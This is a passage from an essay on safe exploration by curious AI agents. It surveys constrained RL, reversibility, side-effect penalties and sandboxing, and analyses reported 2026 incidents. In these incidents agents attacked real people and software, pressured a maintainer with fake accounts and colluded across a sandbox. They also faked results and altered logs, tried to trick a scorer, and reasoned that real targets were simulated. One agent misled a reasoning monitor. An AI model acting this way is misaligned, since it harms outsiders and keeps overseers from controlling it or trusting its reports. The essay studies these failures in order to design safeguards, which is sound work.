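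The method was less successful at staying within the safety limits in harder tasks, where it had to work from camera images. It still broke them much less than other methods did, but it first had 200,000 practice steps in which unsafe actions were not penalized.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work. It starts with a cautious policy learned from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the budget is 3 disturbances and the agent has already caused 2, it could take an action with an estimated further cost of 0.5 but not one of 1.2.

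This agent also earns an intrinsic reward for uncertainty. It stayed within its limits throughout learning in all five simulated tasks where the researchers changed the physics after the initial training. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit while learning.

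In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), each plan must stay within the budget under every model in a plausible set. The method also replaces the curiosity bonus with a requirement that the agent learn at least a certain amount in each attempt. If the plan with the highest task reward already teaches it enough, the agent does no extra exploring, whereas a bonus would still give it a reason to explore. If no safe plan would teach it enough, it stops exploring altogether.

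In three runs, the method also kept a real race car within its cost limit, while a version that used only an average estimate had higher costs. But the limit applies to the average total cost of an attempt, which does not rule out one serious accident. The method also assumes somebody returns the car to the start after each attempt.

Both 2026 methods come with proofs that the agent will probably stay within budget. The proofs assume, among other things, that the surroundings follow fairly smooth rules with random noise of a known kind. This assumption is reasonable for a car on a track but a poor fit for an office where a colleague keeps moving papers around.

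### Undoing an action

An agent can safely make more mistakes if it can reverse them. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and to return to the starting position. A robot abandoned an attempt if it estimated that it would not be able to get back.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) added an undo step that returned the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. In two simple test environments, this reduced catastrophic failures and illegal moves by more than 99% and raised total reward by 55–66% compared with a basic learning method. Most of the benefit came from the undo step. Estimating which actions were reversible, without being able to undo them, made the agent perform worse. However, the undo step relies on restoring an earlier state exactly, which is possible in a simulation but not in an office.

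Real agents also have trouble recognising what they cannot undo. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) asked a model that handles both images and text to judge whether a robot could still recover from its current situation. The model's answers were almost useless. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal image data did well, so that data contained the relevant information. But such classifiers did not work on types of task they had not been trained on.

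Only some of what a software agent does is easier to reverse than breaking a cup. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what a language-model agent has in its working memory from what it has changed in the world. A program can always delete the agent's record of sending an email, but the recipient will still have the email.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five levels of reversibility. The level can depend on how the agent uses the tool and on whether anyone saved the earlier state. They tested a guard that uses these levels to decide when an agent needs approval. In recordings of earlier runs, it would have stopped the action behind each of the 29 successful attacks that could be traced to one. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, would have stopped 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across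 1,209 harmless runs.

The levels are less certain. One reviewer, working with an AI system, approved 148 ratings, but only 75 matched the researchers' own. Experiments with files and databases also showed that later changes can prevent a recovery that would have worked earlier.

Reversing an action does not always reverse the harm. If the robot puts the papers back an hour later, the colleague may already have gone into a meeting without them.

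### Penalties for side effects

The penalty of 1 per disturbance works only if the engineers thought of disturbances in advance. An agent may also do things they did not think of, such as breaking a vase, blocking a door or deleting a file. These are side effects, meaning changes that the agent's goal did not require. Researchers have looked for a general penalty that would discourage side effects without engineers having to list them.

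*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the situations an agent can still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and penalizes the agent for any loss. If the agent smashes a vase, it is penalized because it can no longer reach any situation with an intact vase. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back.

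*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The engineers can choose these auxiliary goals at random. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula clearly:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and a₀ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took the action and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. The scale can be the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing.

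Suppose the office robot has two auxiliary goals, stacking blocks and filing the papers. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so the scale is 1.4.

| Action | Blocks | Filing | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Move the papers to another shelf | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Shred the papers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.43 |

With λ = 1, the penalty for shredding the papers easily outweighs the robot's reward of 0.15, but the penalty for moving them doesn't, because the robot still knows where they are. The formula doesn't measure the effect on the colleague, who no longer knows where to find them.

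Penalizing gains as well as losses matters when the agent could avoid being switched off. In the 2019 paper's small grid worlds, agents with the full penalty passed all five tests, while agents with relative reachability failed two, including one that required leaving an off-switch alone. Disabling the switch does not reduce what an agent can do later, so a penalty for losses alone does not discourage it.

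In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulations. Overman and Bayati's 2026 method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. It also adjusts λ after each action, raising it when harm is detected and lowering it otherwise. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the researchers' target. But the method can't respond to harm that no one detects, so λ would fall even if the colleague had been harmed.

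Other researchers have included the effects on other people in the agent's reward. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent estimate how others are doing by applying some of its own rewards to their situation. This requires no knowledge of their goals, but it fails when their needs differ from the agent's, such as when a colleague benefits from a tidy desk and the robot does not.

*Be Considerate* (2021) adds a term to the agent's reward for other agents' expected future rewards, and engineers can give different individuals different weights. Suppose moving the papers cuts the colleague's chance of finishing a report from 0.9 to 0.6. With a weight of 0.5, this loss of 0.3 becomes a penalty of 0.15, which cancels the robot's reward of 0.15 for moving them. Other agents' expected rewards are closer to what matters to bystanders than a measure of the robot's own abilities, but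 the robot has to know, or learn, what the colleague is trying to do.

### A gate modelled on the rats

None of these methods reproduces the whole pattern that Siviy and others saw in rats, which stopped playing quickly, returned slowly and kept scanning for danger. A gate on exploration could copy it with three rules:

1. The agent stops exploring as soon as its risk estimate reaches an upper threshold, such as 0.20.
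2. It resumes only after the estimate has stayed below a lower threshold, such as 0.05, for a set time, such as an hour. A single reading of 0.05 or more restarts the clock.
3. It keeps estimating the risk all the time, including while it explores.

During a pause, engineers could set β to zero so that the agent has no incentive to explore. It could continue its assigned work if that was safe. A language-model agent may have no intrinsic reward to switch off, so its gate could instead block tools that change things and allow read-only tools.

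Two thresholds prevent the agent from switching back and forth. If the risk readings were 0.19, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.22, an agent with one threshold at 0.20 would stop exploring, start and stop again within moments. Thermostats use a gap between two temperatures, called hysteresis, for the same reason. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) showed that small measurement errors near a boundary can make standard learned controllers fail, and added such a gap to fix the problem.

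This gate lets the agent resume, unlike traditional safety systems, in which a backup controller that takes over stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) noted that little research existed on handing control back.

The rats' behavior suggests two refinements. A warning could apply only to the place where the danger appeared, and the agent could wait less time when it can check directly that the danger has passed. The week observed in rats is no guide to how long an agent should wait, though.

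The gate could also get stuck. If the risk estimate includes uncertainty and the agent learns nothing while paused, the estimate may never fall below 0.05. Just as a wary rat looks out from its hide box, a paused agent needs a harmless way to gather information, such as watching from a distance or asking someone.

This gate is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on a curiosity-driven agent. Hu and colleagues' system is the closest to it, because it monitors risk constantly and keeps the expert in control for a short time. But it uses only one threshold at any moment and doesn't reward curiosity. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) reports that some robots already use different thresholds for starting and stopping exploration, but those thresholds don't depend on risk. A fair test would run the same curious agent with this gate and with a single threshold, in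 a place where a hazard leaves and sometimes returns, and compare harm and learning.

### How does the agent learn what is dangerous?

All these methods need an estimate of risk, and an agent may have to take risks to learn that estimate. Better planning can't fully remove this problem. ActSafe and the two 2026 methods all assume that engineers can supply at least one safe policy at the start.

An agent can get this knowledge without having accidents itself. Recovery RL trains its risk estimator on existing data before the agent starts exploring. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a few examples of danger, as a parent might, and it learned to avoid similar situations in a simulated street without first experiencing them. Engineers can also build in some warnings, such as never to touch a medicine cabinet.

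Prior knowledge will still have gaps, and its errors may understate the danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this problem in learned cost estimates, which tend to be too low and so lead agents to break their limits. It adds an internally generated cost to counter the bias. Pessimism also counters underestimation, but only if the agent's models include the possibility of harm. If all three of the office robot's models predicted a cost of 0, using the worst prediction would change nothing.

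### Whose harm counts?

A rat's caution protects its own body, but a robot has no incentive to avoid damage unless engineers write a damage penalty into its objective. A penalty that covers only damage to the robot would leave bystanders as unprotected as the porpoises were.

This choice matters because none of the experiments shows that an agent would avoid kinds of harm that its cost left out. In the race-car tests, costs came from hitting tyres. Hu and colleagues counted collisions and leaving the road, which protects other drivers from a crash but not from, say, a car that blocks a junction while it waits for the expert.

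Even a well-chosen measure of harm can hide who is harmed. With a limit of one disturbance in ten sessions, an office of twenty people would have few disturbances, but they might all fall on the person whose desk has the most to explore. Engineers could set a separate limit for each person, or a limit of zero for anyone who has not agreed to take part.

Designers also have to decide how the agent will detect a disturbance. If it counts complaints, it has no reason to avoid disturbing people who never complain, and it could reduce its penalty by moving things when nobody is looking. A better measure might combine complaints with a record of what the agent moved, although that would also penalise it for tidying up when asked.

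### When caution stops learning

An agent that never explores may be safe, but it learns very little. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this trade-off in a small grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent rewarded for information discovered the most but often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died because it stayed where it started. An agent given the sum of the two rewards balanced exploration and safety better, exploring most of the world and avoiding the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

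A threshold's level matters in a similar way. Sanchez and colleagues varied the level at which their agent's fear response activated and got a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. A gate with very low thresholds could have the same effect by keeping the agent paused at every unfamiliar object.

Excessive caution can also lead to a learning trap, like the one in Liquin and Gopnik's block game. An agent that mistakenly classes a harmless drawer as dangerous will not open it, so it will keep overestimating the risk. Engineers can let the agent check such cases in a simulation or with the drawer's owner standing by. They will have to choose which warnings are worth checking, because an agent that wrongly avoids a drawer learns a little less, but one that tests a correct warning about a medicine cabinet could hurt someone.

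## How can an agent know, and show, that it is free to explore?

An agent needs much less caution in a place where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Engineers can build such places, but the agent must be able to tell whether it is in one. People who see an agent trying things out have a related problem, because they can't tell whether anyone has allowed it to.

### Places set apart

The usual solution is a sandbox, like the one that kept Cloos and colleagues' island agents off the internet. Inside it, most curious agents explore the whole time. *When should agents explore?* (2021) points out that researchers usually give agents intrinsic rewards throughout training. Another common method has the agent occasionally take a random action, and most of these periods of exploration are short. Young animals instead play for a while, at an age when others feed and protect them, and then do something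 else.

In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the writer Gwern proposes giving a similar period to reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which are trained by reward. For the first steps of each training episode the reward is always 0, and then the task starts as usual. Gwern's example is Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. The engineers kept changing the simulation's settings, so the hand had to work out each time how it moved. But every episode began with the cube in its grip, and dropping the cube brought a heavy penalty. The hand had no chance to stretch and shake first, although a few seconds of that might have taught it a lot.

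During free play an agent can't win or lose anything, but training still gives early actions credit for rewards that come later. If bending a finger reveals a stiff joint, and the hand then turns the cube better, the agent learns to bend the finger more often. The agent gets no reward for novelty, so it has no reason to keep watching a flickering screen, which never improves its later score. Gwern suggests including free play in only half the episodes and limiting it there to about 3% of the time, or ten seconds of a five-minute football match. Gwern knew of nobody who had tried the idea.

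An agent can still break things when its reward is 0. Gwern acknowledges that nobody would want a humanoid robot that flailed its arms whenever someone switched it on. If the hand drops the cube during free play and cannot pick it up, the hand loses rewards for the rest of the episode, so it should learn to hold on. This protects the cube, which the task needs, but not a mug on the same table. Restoring everything after free play would solve the problem, but that is possible only in a simulator.

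In another version, free play would vary in length at random. The agent would have to work out from the missing rewards whether it was in a free-play period, and would take bigger risks as it became more certain. But a robot at work may get no reward signal at all, so one that had learned to treat missing rewards as permission to explore might experiment boldly in a warehouse full of people. Engineers could instead explicitly label free play for the agent, which Gwern also considers, but the agent has to be able to rely on the label.

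Other proposals would keep agents in a sandbox for much longer. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* suggests developing altruistic agents by testing them repeatedly in simulated worlds. In one version, the agents would grow up unaware of the world outside, so their developers could see how they behaved when they thought the consequences were real. This test works only if the agent cannot tell a simulation from reality, and such an agent could also mistake reality for a simulation.

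### When the label is wrong

In 2026, agents in several tests harmed or disturbed people outside the tests. These agents were all pursuing tasks people had given them, so the cases show how a setting can fail but don't show how curious agents behave.

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their task. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents also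 risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a task reward alone can lead to quite bold exploration.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from hacking exercises. The instructions told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new software in isolation.

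The next report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less serious actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The actions included submitting a sensitive form and obtaining data that a site charged for. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

One of these agents had a job close to open-ended exploration. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it found a police form and submitted an invented tip. The agent was on the real internet and nobody had mislabelled the setting, but its instructions had a gap. They ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but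 they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also deliberately left internet access on when it tested how well agents could attack a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The institute says no harm resulted.

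Better barriers would have prevented some of these incidents, but they probably won't prevent all future ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An agent told that it is in a sandbox should therefore allow for the chance that it isn't.

### How sure does the agent have to be?

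Suppose that exploring gains B if the agent is in a sandbox and does harm H if it is in the real world. The agent gives probability p to being in the real world. The expected value of exploring is:

(1 − p) × B − p × H

Multiplying out gives B − p × (B + H), which is above zero only when:

p < B / (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 999, the limit is 1/1,000, so the agent should explore only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a sandbox.

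| Probability of being in the real world | Expected value of exploring |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | +0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | −9 |
| 5% | −49 |

Anthropic's researchers paused a copy of the transcript from the malicious upload and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%. They reminded it that it had said it would not take the step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 called the 5% "a lazy hedge", lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, and defended going ahead.

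The model also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not itself the harmful act. This argument has some merit, because at 5% the rule allows any action whose harm would be less than 19 times its benefit. But the model wanted the account to upload malicious software, so H should include the harm of the whole plan.

The rule still allows some exploration when the agent is unsure. If reading a real file would do harm of only 0.1, the limit rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%. The rule assumes that exploring gains nothing outside the sandbox, which is too strict for an agent that has to learn about the place where it works. If the agent gains B in either setting, the condition becomes p × H < B. With H at 999 the limit hardly changes, but the agent can read the low-harm file even if it is certain that the file is real.

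A very reliable label may still not be reliable enough. If a company runs 10,000 environments labelled as sandboxes and 20 of them have an open connection by mistake, an agent that knows only this should put p at 0.2%, twice the limit in the example. If the agent then sees something that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a sandbox, p rises to about 9%.

Checking is often the best choice. Suppose exploring in the sandbox gains the agent 1, and p, the chance that it is somewhere else, is 5%. If the agent can find out for certain where it is, it will explore only in the sandbox, and its expected gain is 0.95 minus whatever it loses by checking. So it should ask unless it would lose nearly as much by asking as it could gain by exploring.

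This depends on an honest estimate of p, which an agent in the middle of a task may not produce. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the upload incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of cases. It read most of the rest as part of the simulation. For instance, when security scanners installed its software, it treated them as actors in the exercise.

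Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence when it was not already pursuing a plan. Engineers could therefore have a person or a fresh copy of the model estimate p, instead of the agent proposing to go ahead. A fresh copy may make the same mistakes as the first, but it has not spent hours working towards a particular answer.

### What permission does in training

Permission can also change what a model learns from its own behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests report success when the program did not work. The model learned to cheat. As IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* recounts, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools,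 although nobody had trained it to do so.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented such shortcuts as acceptable. The model still took them more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They call the method inoculation prompting. They argue that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so cheating when it shouldn't makes it more likely to misbehave in other ways, and that the same action doesn't have this association when it is permitted.

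This is close to what Bateson called a play frame, in which a nip does not mean what a bite would. But two animals maintain a play frame together, and either can end it. The developers set this one alone, which they were entitled to do because the shortcuts cheated only them. They could not have given the model permission to attack a stranger's software.

The permission also left the habit in place. Engineers who tell an agent to try anything in a sandbox might keep it from learning that it is the kind of agent that ignores rules, but they would still have trained it to try anything. They would need some other way to make it stop when it left the sandbox.

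### Telling a model that its target is real

Telling an agent that it is no longer in a sandbox might make it stop. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the UK institute's incident. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another program simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

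Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even after the researchers had added all 16 pieces of information. But when they asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

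Two other changes had much more effect:

| What researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was real (UK institute) | Continued the attack in every run |
| The same 16, plus a section telling it not to attack (UK institute) | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| A line just before its next move, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica (Anthropic) | Never uploaded the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs |

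An explicit instruction not to attack cut Mythos 5's attacks from every run to 12% of runs, though Järviniemi and colleagues find it worrying that the model still attacked at all. It responded far more to the prohibition than to facts from which it could have inferred the prohibition. Anthropic's result suggests that a fact can be enough to stop the model if it is blunt and recent. Weaker evidence led the model to write more often that the internet might be real, but did not make it more likely to stop. The two groups studied different incidents, so we can't tell from their figures whether the wording or the position of the message mattered more.

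The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were poor, as many were. The software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI too, although many human programmers use such assistants. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave invalid reasons of this sort more often than any other model. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the answer that would let the attack continue.

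### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new scenarios, all simulated, in which a model had a hacking exercise to solve and could attack an outsider to do it. This is how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider:

| Model | Runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
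| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures have different explanations. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so the model might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement may therefore come from having better values or just from being better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

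A model that concludes its surroundings are fake has an excuse to go ahead. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attacked in about a third of runs. But a model that concludes someone is checking whether it behaves well has a reason to hold back. A curious agent may have left a colleague's files alone during a test because it suspected it was being checked, and its developers would then learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

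Engineers can avoid relying on the agent's beliefs by making harm impossible, which reduces H in the rule instead of requiring a better estimate of p from the agent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that AISI's own tests must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This standard is harder to meet in an office or on a public website, where the agent is useful partly because it can change things.

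### Letting other people know

The Philadelphia police could not have known that a program wrote the tip they received. They flagged it as spam, but they would not have had to judge it at all if it had been labeled "automated test". When an agent explores around people, it could announce what it is about to try, ask whoever the action would affect, keep a log that they can read, and stop if someone objects. The experiments of 2026 tested parts of this routine, mostly by accident, and each part they tested had a weakness.

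An announcement is useful only if somebody reads or hears it in time. Paliskara and colleagues' agents often acted with relevant messages still unread, and did better when they had to read them before acting. An office robot that says "I'm going to move these papers" while already lifting them protects its colleague no more than if it had said nothing. If it announces every small action, people will soon stop listening. It would make more sense for the robot to announce only actions that are hard to reverse, and then pause before acting.

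**Asking permission.** In another of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that the attack was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target and its systems were reachable. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Asking whether the attack was authorised might therefore have prevented the incident, provided that the model asked someone who could answer. The person who sets a task can say whether a company is in scope, but cannot consent to an attack on the company's behalf.

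An agent's log is much better evidence of what it did if a separate system writes it and the agent can't change it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small trials and easy to spot. The agents also altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them edit the original records from which the transcripts came.

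Even an untouched log can mislead if it consists of the agent's own explanations. Anthropic tried a monitor that read models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. A plain list of what the agent touched would be more useful to a bystander than the agent's explanation of why it thought this was all right.

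**Stopping.** Anthropic replayed three of the four incidents with a message reminding the model that it must not interact with anything outside its task. This is close to an objection, although it came from the user and not from a bystander. Whether Mythos 5 stopped depended on how recently the message had arrived:

| Steps the model had taken since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
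| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A rat that squeaks and stops playing ends the game even if its partner wants to go on. A written objection doesn't stop an agent by itself, but engineers could connect it to something that takes away the agent's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that already does this for one kind of danger. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, a separate program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A button on the colleague's desk could stop the office robot's arm in the same way. Someone who disliked the robot could keep pressing the button, so the employer would need a rule for that too.

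### Signals that are hard to fake

An agent can write "only exploring" before any action, harmless or not, so the words don't show that the action is harmless. A dog that bows to invite play at least puts its head in a vulnerable position. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be a signal that limits what it can do. A robot could explore with its arm at a quarter of its normal speed and with too little force to hurt anyone, and people nearby could see that it was doing so. A software agent could explore through an account that can read files but not change them. In both cases, the limit would signal that the agent is exploring and also act as a safeguard. The motor controller or the file server has to enforce the limit, though, because an agent that sets its own limits can also lift them.

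A signal also protects only those who receive it and can respond. OpenAI's agents developed their own conventions, including the messages HOLD, VETO and STOP. These helped them organise their work, but Hugging Face, the target of that work, had no say in it.

Researchers could test the whole routine by putting the same curious agent into a shared office or software project with and without the routine. They could record how often people object, how often the agent stops, what it damages and how much it still learns. Some of the people should be too busy to read any announcements, as they would be in a real office.
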